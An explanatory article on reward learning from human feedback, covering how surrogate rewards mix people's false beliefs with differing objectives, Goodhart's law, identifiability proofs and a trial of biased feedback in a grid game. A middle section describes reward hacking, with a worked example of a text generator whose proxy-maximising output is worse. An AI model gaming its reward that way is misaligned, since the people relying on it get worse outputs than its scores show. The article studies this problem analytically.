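# Surrogate rewards and human bias: how a reward learned from people can mix mistaken beliefs with different objectives

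## What are reward functions, proxies and human models?

Reward learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a machine infers what people want from their behavior or feedback, then uses the result as its objective. Engineers use it when they cannot write down the objective themselves. Robots learn this way from demonstrations and corrections. Companies also use it to train chatbots. They collect people's choices between pairs of answers, fit a numerical score to those choices, and train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

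But feedback depends on what people believe as well as what they want. A person may reject a plan because she dislikes its outcome or because she is mistaken about what the outcome would be. A learner that fits only a score to her feedback has to represent both causes in that score. The computer scientists Ze Gong and Yu Zhang call such a score a *surrogate reward*. A machine that maximises it can end up pursuing a person's mistake as if it were a goal.

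### A robot, a ledge and a detour

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal and can take either of two routes. The ledge route takes two moves, one onto the ledge and one off it to the goal. The detour takes six. Every move costs 1 point, reaching the goal earns 10, and a fall loses 100 and ends the trip. The ledge is dry and the robot never slips on it, but the person giving the robot feedback believes that it is slippery and that the robot would fall one time in ten. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, by Shaheen, West and Zhang, uses the same point values in its experimental grid worlds. Slippery ground there has a one-in-three chance of a slip, but this example uses one in ten to keep the arithmetic simple.

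Researchers model problems like this as a *Markov decision process*. The standard definitions come from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. A *state* is a situation the agent can be in, such as the tile on which the robot stands, and an *action* is something it can do there. The *dynamics*, T, give the probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. That probability depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier, which is what "Markov" means. A *policy*, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. A *reward function*, r, attaches a number to each step, and the *return* is the total that the agent collects:

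$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. When γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards, so it is 10 − 2 = 8 for the ledge and 10 − 6 = 4 for the detour.

The *value function*, V, is the return an agent can expect from a given state onwards if it follows a given policy. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which builds the value of a state out of the values of the states that can come next:

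$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[r(s, a, s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

The value of a state depends on the dynamics, T, as well as the reward function, so two people with the same reward function can give the same state different values. When the robot is on the ledge, one move from the goal, the value of its state under the true dynamics is −1 + 10 = 9. Under the person's *believed dynamics*, T_H, it is −1 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −2. Including the move onto the ledge, she expects −3 from the ledge and 4 from the detour, so she wants the robot to take the detour. She scores goals, falls and moves exactly as the designer does, so the disagreement comes entirely from T_H.

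### Learning a reward from people

For some tasks, a designer can write the reward function directly. In chess, it can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position (Van Roy, 2025, *Reward Learning*). Even in chess, Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a program for taking pieces, because it might find a way to take them while losing the game. In messier domains, there may be infinitely many states to score, and whatever the designer writes will be a *proxy reward*, meaning any reward function that an agent optimises in place of the one people want. A reward that a learner fits to feedback is also a proxy. The *human's reward*, r_H, expresses what the person giving feedback wants, and the *engineered reward*, r_A, is the one the designer writes down.

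To get from feedback to a reward, the learner needs a *human model*: an assumed link from what a person wants and believes to the feedback she gives. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one such model covers most of the feedback types that researchers had tried. It treats every piece of feedback as a choice $c$ from a set of options $C$, and it makes better options exponentially more likely:

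$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, G(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, G(c'))}$$

$G(c)$ is the return that the person expects from option $c$. β measures how reliably she picks the best option: at β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost never errs. This is the *softmax choice model*, which psychologists and economists also use under names such as "logit" and "Boltzmann-rational". Jeon and colleagues derive it from an assumption about people who settle for good enough. If we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best on average, this model assumes as little else about her as possible.

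With two options the formula shrinks to

$$P(\text{ledge}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-\beta\,[G(\text{ledge}) - G(\text{detour})]\big)}$$

and only the difference between the returns matters. Set β = 0.5. Someone who knows that the ledge is dry sees a difference of 8 − 4 = 4 and picks the ledge with probability 1/(1 + e^−2), or about 0.88. The person who thinks it slippery sees −3 − 4 = −7 and picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^3.5), or about 0.03.

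That calculation was for a *pairwise comparison*, in which the person sees two plans and picks one. In a *demonstration* she shows the robot a route herself, and the options are all the routes she could have shown. If the ledge and the detour are the only ones, she demonstrates the detour 97 times in 100. Unlike in a comparison, the learner has to guess which routes she considered, and it may guess wrong. *Ratings* can also be modelled as choices. Jeon and colleagues read a +1 or −1 as a comparison between what the robot did and what the person expected it to do. If she expected the detour and the robot sets off along the ledge, she approves with probability 0.03, the same as her probability of choosing the ledge over the detour. They also treat physical corrections and switching the robot off as choices of this kind.

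The learner then looks for the reward function that makes the recorded feedback most probable. A Bayesian learner instead keeps a probability for every candidate reward function and updates them all. For comparisons, Van Roy sets out a method that Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017. The learner adds up the rewards in each of two stretches of behaviour, puts the difference through the two-option formula, and adjusts the reward function until the predicted choices match the real ones. As *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it, language-model training still follows this pattern. Developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to score highly on it, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model.

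### The assumption of shared dynamics

Calculating the expected return $G(c)$ requires a model of the dynamics, which describes where each option leads. The person uses her own model, T_H. The learner cannot observe T_H, so it uses T, or its best estimate of T, and in effect assumes that T_H = T. Shaheen and colleagues find this assumption across the main families of reward learning, from early methods that learn from expert demonstrations to deep-learning methods that learn from preferences. They add that researchers often make it without noticing.

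Relying on T_H, the person's own model of the environment, sometimes does no damage. People may know the environment well, or they may be judging a finished recording that shows the outcome. If the video shows the robot crossing the ledge and reaching the goal, a person who followed the softmax model exactly would score it 8, however slippery she thought the ledge was. (Real people might still mark it down for recklessness.) But when she judges a plan, or a clip that stops halfway across, she has to use T_H to predict the ending.

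Under the softmax model, the learner cannot write off her odd choices as noise. If the ledge returns 8 and the detour 4, and the person knows this, she picks the ledge at least half the time at every possible β, so no amount of randomness gets the rate down to 3%. A learner that assumes T_H = T can only change the reward, most easily by lowering it for being on the ledge. Shaheen and colleagues describe the same effect in users who avoid a safe shortcut because they wrongly think it is dangerous. The agent may learn that these users prefer long paths. Gong and Zhang's surrogate reward is the general form of this substitution, in which a changed reward stands in for a mistaken belief.

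### Different beliefs or a different objective

People can also avoid the ledge for good reasons. Suppose a gardener knows that the ledge is dry but has seedlings growing along it, and counts the damage from a crossing as 11 points. The gardener's return from the ledge is 8 − 11 = −3.

| | Believed chance of a fall | Damage from crossing | Expected return, ledge | Expected return, detour | Chance of choosing the ledge (β = 0.5) |
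|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0.88 |
| Mistaken person | 1 in 10 | 0 | −3 | 4 | 0.03 |
| Gardener | 0 | 11 | −3 | 4 | 0.03 |

The mistaken person differs from the designer in her beliefs about the environment (T_H ≠ T), while the gardener differs from the designer in the objective (r_H ≠ r_A). A person could easily differ in both.

On this map, the mistaken person and the gardener make exactly the same choices, so a learner that assumes shared dynamics will fit the same reward to both. But the robot should stay off the ledge for the gardener and cross it for the mistaken person, preferably after telling her that it is dry. The learned reward therefore suits the gardener but is a bad proxy for the mistaken person.

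### Goodhart's law

The usual warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, which began as a joke about monetary policy. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, estimated how much money people in Britain would hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relation looked stable. The Bank used it to argue for relying on interest rates instead of direct limits on lending, and the policy changed in 1971. Within a couple of years the equation for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, had broken down. Goodhart recalls in his memoir *Whither Now?* that similar equations were failing in most developed countries, and that the worst failure was almost always in the measure of money the central bank had chosen to monitor. He attributes much of the British failure to the new regime, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits and so changed the behaviour the equation described.

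Goodhart turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, lists his paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first reference to Goodhart's law. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern published the best-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

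A proxy can be wrong even where Goodhart's law doesn't apply. Wang and colleagues call a reward *misspecified* whenever it fails to rank outcomes as the true objective does. The reward learned from the mistaken person is misspecified from the start, because it ranks the detour above the ledge, while her own reward, combined with the true dynamics, ranks the ledge above the detour. Comparing the two routes reveals the error before the robot has optimised anything. Optimisation still makes the result worse, since a robot that tossed a coin would average 6 and one that maximises the learned reward gets 4. But Goodhart's law describes a regularity that collapses under optimisation, and the proxy never tracked the target on this choice.

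Goodhart's law concerns proxies that do track their target, until someone leans on them. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a tiny example. A text generator can give three answers to a question:

| Answer | How often the generator gives it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

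In the generator's ordinary output, higher scores go with higher quality, because nearly all the answers are A or B and the proxy ranks those two correctly. Without any selection by score, the average quality is 0.74. If the generator draws four answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the average rises to 0.84. If it draws a hundred, the average falls to 0.47, because the sample usually includes C, which has the highest score. A generator that maximises the score gives C every time.

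Wang and colleagues call this pattern *reward hacking*. Optimisation shifts a system towards outputs on which the proxy is high and the true reward is falling. This is hard to catch early because, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out, the breakdown may not show at all under weak optimisation. In the example, the proxy worked at four draws, so someone who tested it there would not have seen the problem. A learned penalty for ledges could fail in the same way on a larger map, if the best route that avoids every ledge runs through something nobody thought to score.

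The effects of optimising an imperfect proxy vary. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the proxy is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) includes a proof that an imperfect proxy can still improve results if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

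## How can one surrogate reward hold a false belief and a different objective?

Gong and Zhang came from robotics to the problem of distinguishing the mistaken person from the gardener. They wanted robots whose behaviour makes sense to the people watching, so they needed to learn what those people expect, preferably without learning their beliefs and wants separately.

### Robots that behave as people expect

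Their starting point was *explicable planning*, in which a robot accepts a somewhat worse plan if an observer would find it less surprising. *What Do You Want Me To Do?*, Gong's 2022 doctoral dissertation, describes two earlier approaches. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues used labels to learn what people expect of a robot, then pushed the planner towards plans that scored well against those expectations. In 2019, Kulkarni and colleagues minimised the distance between the robot's plan and the expected one, but took the observer's model as given. Both groups assumed that every action's outcome is certain. They also allowed for an observer who is wrong about the dynamics, but not for one who has a different objective.

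Gong and Zhang dropped both restrictions in a 2021 workshop paper, *Explicable Policy Search via Preference-Based Learning under Human Biases*, and in a longer version the next year. The longer paper opens with a drone flying in a strong wind that the observer hasn't noticed. She expects a nearly straight flight, but the wind makes that impossible. The drone can fly one wide curve, which is efficient, or it can zigzag, which takes several sharp turns but looks more like what she expects. An explicable drone may zigzag, while one that optimizes only for its task flies the curve.

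### From two decision problems to one reward

Gong and Zhang, in *Explicable Policy Search* (2022), set up two Markov decision processes with the same states, actions, starting conditions and discount rate. The agent's problem, (T, r_A), consists of the true dynamics and the engineered reward. The observer's problem, (T_H, r_H), consists of the dynamics she believes in and the reward she wants the agent to pursue. They assume she is noisily rational in solving her own problem, so better actions are more likely but not certain. The solution is π_H, the policy she expects the agent to follow.

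A *trajectory*, τ, is a full record of states and actions. Its probability is the chance of the starting state, ρ(s₀), multiplied by the chance of each action and each outcome along the way. The agent and the observer assign different probabilities to the same trajectory:

$$p(\tau) = \rho(s_0)\prod_t T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

$$p_H(\tau) = \rho(s_0)\prod_t T_H(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi_H(a_t\mid s_t)$$

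How explicable is a policy, then? One could simply reward the agent for trajectories with a high p_H. Gong and Zhang consider this and reject it, because such an agent would do the single most expected thing every time, even if the observer expects some variety. They want each trajectory to turn up about as often as she thinks it will. So they score the policy by the negative of the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

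$$-D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p_H) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[\log\frac{p(\tau)}{p_H(\tau)}\right]$$

The average is over the trajectories the agent actually produces. The score is 0 when the two distributions match and negative otherwise. The agent maximises its return under r_A plus λ times this score, where λ sets how much of that return the designer will give up for explicability.

Now substitute the two products. The starting probabilities cancel and the logarithm turns the products into sums:

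$$-D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p_H) = \mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\sum_t \log T_H + \log \pi_H - \log T - \log \pi\Big]$$

The agent knows its own policy, π, and can estimate T by acting and watching what happens. The other two terms are in the observer's head. But they only ever appear added together, so the agent needs only their sum:

$$u_H = \log T_H(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) + \log \pi_H(a_t\mid s_t)$$

This is the surrogate reward. Gong and Zhang concede that an agent could learn T_H and r_H separately, but consider it impractical because they are tightly coupled in the feedback and a joint model has very many parameters.

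The two remaining terms, −log T and −log π, average out to *entropies*, which measure how unpredictable the environment and the policy are. The complete objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_A + \lambda\,(u_H + H_T + H_\pi)\big)\Big]$$

Strictly, this is an approximation, because the KL score has no discount rate. Gong and Zhang add one so that they can treat the whole bracket as a reshaped reward.

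It helps to regroup the terms. Before discounting, the explicability score at each step is

$$-D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_H)\;-\;D_{KL}(T\,\|\,T_H)$$

The surrogate reward penalizes the agent for doing what the observer doesn't expect and for going where she is wrong about what will happen. Her reward function, r_H, affects the surrogate reward only through π_H, the behavior she expects. She also uses her beliefs about what will happen, T_H, to work out π_H, and T_H appears again directly in the second penalty.

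The regrouping also shows that the environment's entropy, H_T, offsets a penalty that u_H would otherwise impose on all randomness, including randomness that the observer fully understands. If the observer correctly believes that some outcome is a fair coin toss, log T_H contributes −0.69 and H_T contributes +0.69, so the agent gains nothing by seeking it out. This corrects part of Gong and Zhang's commentary. They interpret H_T as an incentive to seek out the more random parts of the world, where the agent's choices matter less and its trajectory can more easily pass for the expected one. That is true of H_T by itself, but not when it is combined with log T_H in this example.

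### Asking what people expect

To learn u_H, the agent takes short segments from its own trajectories, shows them to a person in pairs and asks which is more *expected*. It then fits u_H with the two-option softmax formula, using the sum of u_H over each segment as that segment's score.

This differs from ordinary preference learning only in the question the agent asks. If the agent shows the mistaken person finished recordings and asks which trip was *better*, she will tend to pick a safe ledge crossing, since she can see how it ended. If it asks which was more *expected*, she will tend to pick the detour, because she did not think the robot would choose the ledge or be safe there. Her answer to the second question reflects her false belief even though she has seen the outcomes.

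"Expected" is also ambiguous. I may expect a cheap robot vacuum to get stuck under the sofa without wanting it to. In Gong and Zhang's model, what the observer expects can't differ from what she wants, because she derives π_H from her own reward, and Gong describes the expectation as the policy that the person wants the agent to follow. Real people asked what they expect may give a forecast instead. One driving study also seems to have mixed expectations with preferences, since the appendix to *Explicable Policy Search* describes participants choosing their "preferred behavior" from each pair.

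### Two people with the same surrogate

Suppose the mistaken person is more pessimistic than before and believes that the robot would fall off the ledge one time in three. She expects it to take the ledge 10% of the time. With the earlier point values, the ledge is worth −28.7 to her and the detour 4, so a softmax model with β of about 0.067 gives the 10%. The gardener still knows that the ledge is dry, and expects the robot to use it 2 times in 29, or about 7%. At the same β, that corresponds to counting the damage to the seedlings as a loss of about 43 points.

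We treat each route as a single action to keep the sums short. Each person then has three possible trips to consider, and u_H for each trip is the logarithm of the probability the person gives it.

| Trip | Mistaken person: probability | u_H | Gardener: probability | u_H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0.9 | −0.11 | 27/29 | −0.07 |
| Ledge, safe crossing | 0.1 × 2/3 = 1/15 | −2.71 | 2/29 | −2.67 |
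| Ledge, fall | 0.1 × 1/3 = 1/30 | −3.40 | 0 | −∞ |

For both of them, the detour is 13.5 times as likely as a safe crossing, which gives a surrogate gap of ln 13.5, or about 2.60. When asked which of those two trips is more expected, both pick the detour with probability 13.5/14.5, or 0.93. They differ over falls, but the ledge is dry, so the robot never falls, and a robot that takes its clips from its own trips has no fall to show them. Repeating the comparison therefore cannot reveal which of the two is answering.

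The gap is 2.6 in each case, but it comes from different sources. For the mistaken person, about 2.2 comes from the policy she expects and 0.4 comes directly from her belief about falls. For the gardener, all of it comes from the expected policy, which reflects a real objection to the ledge.

What will the robot do? The true dynamics here are certain, so H_T is zero, and the combined objective has a simple solution. The odds of the robot choosing the ledge over the detour are

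$$\frac{P(\text{ledge})}{P(\text{detour})} = \frac{\exp(4/\lambda)}{13.5}$$

where 4 is the ledge's advantage under r_A. With λ near 0 the robot nearly always takes the ledge. At λ = 1 it does so 80% of the time and at λ = 2 it does so 35% of the time. As λ grows further, the figure falls towards 2 in 29. That is exactly what the gardener expects but less than the 10% that the mistaken person expects, because a third of her ledge trips end in falls and the robot can't supply those. The closest it can get to her picture of it is to stay off the ledge even more than she thinks it will.

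The robot behaves identically for both people at every λ, and no λ suits both. At λ = 1 it tramples the gardener's seedlings on four trips out of five. On one trip in five it takes a pointless detour for the mistaken person, who wants exactly what the designer wants and loses 4 points each time. A robot that maximised only the learned u_H would always take the detour, which suits only the gardener.

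### What Proposition 1 needs

Gong and Zhang state the central claim as a proposition: there is a unique reward function u_H whose softmax distribution over trajectories matches the one the person expects. The existence half is nearly immediate. Set u_H to log T_H + log π_H, add it up along a trajectory, take the exponential, and the expected probability comes back out. (The argument leaves out the chance of the starting state, which is harmless if every trip starts in the same place.)

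However, the paper makes a slip in notation by writing the surrogate as u_H(s, a), a function of the state and action, when log T_H also depends on the next state. The mistaken person's two ledge trips begin in the same state with the same action and differ only in where the robot ends up, so any function of state and action must score them equally. But she thinks one is twice as likely as the other, so no such function can reproduce her expectations. The proposition as written therefore fails whenever the person believes that an action has several outcomes of unequal probability.

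This matters less for choosing a policy than it seems to. The agent maximises an average over the outcomes that really occur, so it needs only the average of u_H over those outcomes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, make the same point about rewards in general, that letting the reward depend on the next state adds nothing in a fixed environment. And the network that Gong and Zhang trained takes only the state and action as input. But this weakens their statement that u_H holds the "necessary" information for the search. The mistaken person and the gardener have different surrogates that lead to the same policy, so the agent evidently doesn't need everything u_H contains.

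If the next state is included, the surrogate turns out to be surprisingly easy to take apart. The outcome probabilities for any action must add up to 1, so summing over next states leaves the expected policy:

$$\sum_{s'} \exp u_H(s,a,s') = \pi_H(a\mid s)\sum_{s'} T_H(s'\mid s,a) = \pi_H(a\mid s)$$

Dividing exp(u_H) by π_H then gives T_H. For the mistaken person's ledge, 1/15 + 1/30 = 1/10, which is how often she expects the robot to go that way. Dividing each part by 1/10 gives back her 2/3 chance of safety and 1/3 chance of a fall. So someone who had the complete surrogate reward could recover the belief and the expected policy separately.

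The whole function is needed because the sum has to include every outcome that the person believes in, even those that never happen. Those outcomes may be exactly where a false belief differs from a true one. On the dry ledge, a learner gets at most two of the three rows of the table. For those two rows, the mistaken person's surrogate is the gardener's minus a constant, 0.034, which is the only sign of her false belief. The constant arises because her probabilities for the two trips add up to 29/30 instead of 1, since she assigns the other 1/30 to the fall.

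Whether the learner can recover that trace depends on the uniqueness half of the proposition. Gong and Zhang allow trajectories of any length, including a single step. They argue that matching the one-step trajectories fixes u_H up to a constant, and that the constant must be zero because a longer trajectory would count it more than once. But the probabilities sum to 1 separately for each trajectory length, so each length has its own normalising constant. Adding 0.5 to the score of every step therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the argument does not show that the constant is zero.

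If all the trajectories are complete trips, even more reward functions give the same distribution over trips. The ledge route has two moves, and the mistaken person's surrogate is −2.30 for stepping onto the ledge, then −0.41 for crossing safely or −1.10 for falling. Raising the first number by 1 and lowering the other two by 1 gives a different reward function, but the total for every complete trip stays the same, so the distribution over trips does too. Researchers call this change *potential shaping*. It moves reward from one step to another by assigning a number to each state, adding it to the reward for entering that state and subtracting it from the reward for leaving.

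In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what unlimited softmax comparisons can determine about a reward. Comparisons between whole trajectories determine it only up to potential shaping. Comparisons between fragments of any length determine the reward of every possible step, but the proof relies on comparing a single step with an empty fragment, in which nothing happens and the reward is zero. To make that comparison, a person would have to say whether a detour is more expected than nothing at all. Even if the question made sense to her, the mistaken person would pick the detour 47.4% of the time and the gardener would pick it 48.2% of the time, so it would take more than ten thousand answers to tell them apart. The surrogate reward for the fall would still be unknown, since no comparison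 covers an impossible step.

Comparing different kinds of clip would better distinguish the gardener from the mistaken person, if people answered by the formula. One clip might start with the robot already on the ledge and end with it safely across, while the other shows one move along the detour, where nothing can go wrong and there is nothing to choose. The gardener finds the two clips equally expected, but the mistaken person picks the ledge clip only 40% of the time because she thinks crossing safely took some luck. Gong and Zhang use segments instead of whole trips, so their data could in principle contain such comparisons.

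Gong and Zhang don't claim to have reached the unique u_H in practice. They say that finding it might require optimising over all pairs of trajectories, which isn't feasible, and that in their implementation they "simply normalize the learned rewards". The appendix adds that they first clip the rewards to a preset range. Some clipping is unavoidable, since the surrogate is −∞ for anything the person considers impossible. But any normalisation that shifts the scores removes the constant of 0.034 that separates the mistaken person from the gardener. A shift can also change the robot's behaviour when trips have different lengths. The ledge takes two moves and the detour six, so adding 1 to the score of every move increases the detour's lead from 2.60 to 6.60, while subtracting 1 puts the ledge ahead by 1.40. Rescaling also changes the meaning of λ, which began as the penalty per unit of KL divergence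 but which Gong and Zhang tune by hand for each map.

### The reward that stays hidden

Suppose a learner somehow gets past all this and recovers both T_H and π_H exactly. It still doesn't know r_H. Cao and colleagues show how much freedom is left for an agent with *entropy regularisation*, a version of softmax choice in which the agent allows for its own future randomness. Put the person's beliefs in place of the true dynamics, because she plans with hers, and their result is that every reward of the form

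$$r(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi_H(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} T_H(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

produces exactly the policy π_H, whatever function v we choose. They explain it by counting. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n rewards free. Their theorem covers tasks that go on forever. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates it for tasks that end, like a trip to the goal, where the only extra condition is that v is zero after the last step.

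If rewards can also depend on the next state, they can differ in a second way without changing the policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that two rewards give the same softmax policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and by redistribution over next states, which is any change that keeps each action's average reward the same. Redistribution is a serious problem on the ledge. The mistaken person gives 10 points for reaching the goal and −100 for a fall, so with a one-in-three chance of falling she expects −26.7 from the last move. Someone who shares her belief about falls, but gives 0 points for reaching the goal by way of the ledge and −80 for a fall, also expects −26.7. The two therefore have the same T_H, π_H and u_H.

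Now tell both of them that the ledge is dry. The first finds that the route is worth 8 and wants the robot to take it. The second finds that it is worth −2 and still prefers the detour. So the surrogate doesn't settle what a person would want once she knew the truth, even when we can extract her false belief from it perfectly. (A later section takes up what extra evidence or assumptions could settle it.)

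### Biased compared with what?

The workshop paper attributes "human biases" to two sources, the person's belief about the dynamics and the person's reward function. "Bias" is an odd word for the second, since the gardener isn't wrong about anything. It makes sense only if r_A is the standard and r_H is a departure from it, as is the case in explicable planning. There, the designer has given the agent a job, the person is watching, and λ sets how much the agent concedes to her.

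Gong's dissertation also covers a setting where the agent has no engineered reward and must learn the person's objectives, r_H, from her feedback. Gong again warns that a surrogate reward fitted to the feedback is a "biased" version of the objectives, but here the bias is relative to r_H and comes from false beliefs. In the example, a delivery robot on a university campus is fully waterproof, but a user thinks that rain might damage it and prefers it to stay under cover in wet weather. The robot may learn that covered paths are rewarding in themselves and keep to them in sunshine, when even the user would see no reason for it.

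Gong and Zhang strongly defend the first arrangement. They argue that the user's reward should not replace the combination of r_A and u_H, even if the agent could estimate it perfectly, because people have biases and misunderstand the domain. If "the user's reward" means r_H, that is a poor reason. Misunderstandings of the domain belong to T_H, so an agent that knew r_H perfectly could pursue it under the true dynamics without them. Gong's dissertation gives a better reason: the designer may have written facts about the machine into r_A that the user doesn't know or has overlooked. But Gong concedes in the same passage that r_A may not describe the person's preferences accurately, so the designer's reward is hardly a neutral standard either.

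According to Gong, the reasons for indulging a false belief are practical, since such beliefs are hard to change and an agent that ignores them may lose the person's trust. Neither reason depends on the belief being true, and neither applies to a robot working unobserved. Gong and Zhang's simulated experiments provide more evidence about false beliefs than about different objectives. In all four maps, they gave the simulated person false beliefs but left her reward equal to the designer's, on the grounds that the surrogate can encode differences in both. The derivation above shows that it can, but the simulations didn't include anyone with a different objective, such as the gardener.

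The choice of standard makes little difference for the mistaken person, whose belief is false by either one, but for the gardener it determines how a robot treats the seedlings. A robot trying to learn what the gardener wants should count the seedlings as part of its objective. A robot that uses r_A as its standard treats them as an idiosyncrasy of the observer and will go around them only if λ is high enough.

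## Does feedback change when people's beliefs about the environment change?

Gong and Zhang programmed their simulated observer to hold false beliefs and to give feedback that follows those beliefs. Real people might be less consistent. They could think a path is slippery and still choose it out of habit or because it looks shorter. Shaheen and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 211 people, published at the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI in 2026. They gave everyone the same goal and changed what participants believed about the ground.

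### Planning routes for an elf

In online games, participants helped an elf called Elfie plan a route to a cookie without falling into a hole. Each of the 20 maps was a 6-by-12 grid of tiles with 12 to 25 holes. For each map, the researchers computed one ideal policy for stable ground and another for slippery ground, where Elfie slips towards a hole one time in three when she is next to one. Both policies used the same points for moves, falls and the cookie, so only the dynamics differed. Elfie can safely walk beside a hole on stable ground, but a longer route is often better on slippery ground. The researchers chose maps on which the two policies' routes matched for the first three steps and then separated widely.

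Participants first looked at two landscapes, one of dry yellow grass and one of ice and snow. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one. Participants saw two plans on the same map, one along the cliff edges and one well away from them, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely Elfie was to slip on each. They also drew their own routes. These ratings and routes recorded what each person believed and did before the main manipulation.

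Next, participants received "more information" about the ground, again at random. Half read that "cliff edges are completely safe". The others read about "extremely slippery tiles that slope towards the cliffs". Everyone also read that Elfie was always safe on tiles away from the cliffs. Some people therefore saw an icy map but read that the ground was stable, and others saw a grassy map but read that it was slippery. Everyone then re-rated the risk of slipping, and the researchers used the new rating of the cliff-edge plan as the measure of T_H, the participant's believed dynamics.

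### Three kinds of feedback on one scale

Participants then gave feedback in three games, in random order, with a practice map and five scored maps in each. In the comparison game, they picked one of two routes, which the researchers had sampled with some noise from the stable-ground and slippery-ground policies. In the correction game, they started with a finished route and dragged points on it to where they wanted Elfie to go. In the intervention game, a variation on switching a robot off, they could place up to five obstacles in Elfie's way, and each one made her keep the route up to that point and replan the rest.

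To compare such different kinds of feedback, the researchers measured how far each resulting route was from the two ideal ones. They used *dynamic time warping*, which matches up the points of two paths even if one path is longer, then adds up the gaps between them. The score was

$$Y = \frac{d_{\text{stable}} + (125 - d_{\text{slippery}})}{2}$$

where the two $d$ terms are a participant's average distances from the stable-ground and slippery-ground routes. The number 125 is the distance between a straight path and one that hugs the perimeter of the map. If the two ideal routes are 125 apart, someone who follows the slippery-ground route exactly scores 125 and someone who follows the stable-ground route exactly scores 0. Higher scores therefore mean more cautious feedback. The researchers converted the scores to standard deviations, so an effect of 1 is as large as the typical spread between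 scores.

### How much of the change went through belief?

If people who read the danger text give more cautious feedback, the text evidently affected their feedback, but not necessarily by changing their beliefs about slipping. *Causal mediation analysis* divides an effect into an indirect part, which passes through a given intermediate step, and a direct part, which covers every other route.

Surgeons have the same problem. In *Exploring mechanisms of action in clinical trials of complex surgical interventions* (2020), Sharples, Papachristofi and colleagues analysed a trial comparing surgery with and without an added heart procedure. The share of patients whose normal heart rhythm was restored was 17 percentage points higher with the procedure. Patients who had the procedure were also more likely to have a small sac removed from the heart, which might have helped by itself. They attributed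 about 1 of the 17 points to removing the sac and the other 16 to the procedure.

In the elf trial, the intermediate step is the perceived risk of slipping. Shaheen and colleagues estimated how much the text changed that risk and how much the feedback changed per unit of risk, then multiplied the two. They ran the analysis separately for grass and ice. The signs are negative because the comparison goes from the danger text to the safe one.

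| | Grass (stable setting) | Ice (slippery setting) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the safe text on perceived risk | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Change in caution per unit of perceived risk | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect, through perceived risk | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| 95% interval for the indirect effect | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
| Direct effect, by all other routes | −0.475 | −0.662 |

On grass, reading the safe text instead of the danger text lowered perceived risk by 1.326 standard deviations. Each standard deviation of perceived risk was associated with 0.448 more caution in the feedback, and multiplying the two gives the indirect effect of −0.593. To get the intervals, the researchers drew 20,000 plausible values for each of the two links, multiplied them in pairs and kept the middle 95% of the results. Neither interval includes zero.

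The direct and indirect effects add up to about −1.07 on grass and −0.99 on ice. The text therefore changed feedback by roughly one standard deviation in both settings, which is a large effect for a few sentences. Perceived risk accounts for about 56% of the total on grass and 33% on ice.

The trial shows that belief mattered in both settings, but it doesn't establish whether it mattered equally. The difference between the two indirect effects is −0.267, with an interval from −0.641 to 0.102. The interval includes zero, but it also includes a difference almost twice as large as the indirect effect on ice. This evidence is too weak to confirm that the effect doesn't depend on the landscape, as Shaheen and colleagues claim it does.

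Feedback type made no detectable difference either. Neither the link from perceived risk to feedback nor the direct effect varied significantly between comparisons, corrections and interventions. The smallest p-value in these tests was 0.120, above the usual threshold of 0.05, though the tests could again have missed a smaller difference. Shaheen and colleagues conclude that a designer can't expect to escape the problem by switching from, say, comparisons to corrections. That conclusion requires only that false beliefs can affect both types, not that they affect them equally.

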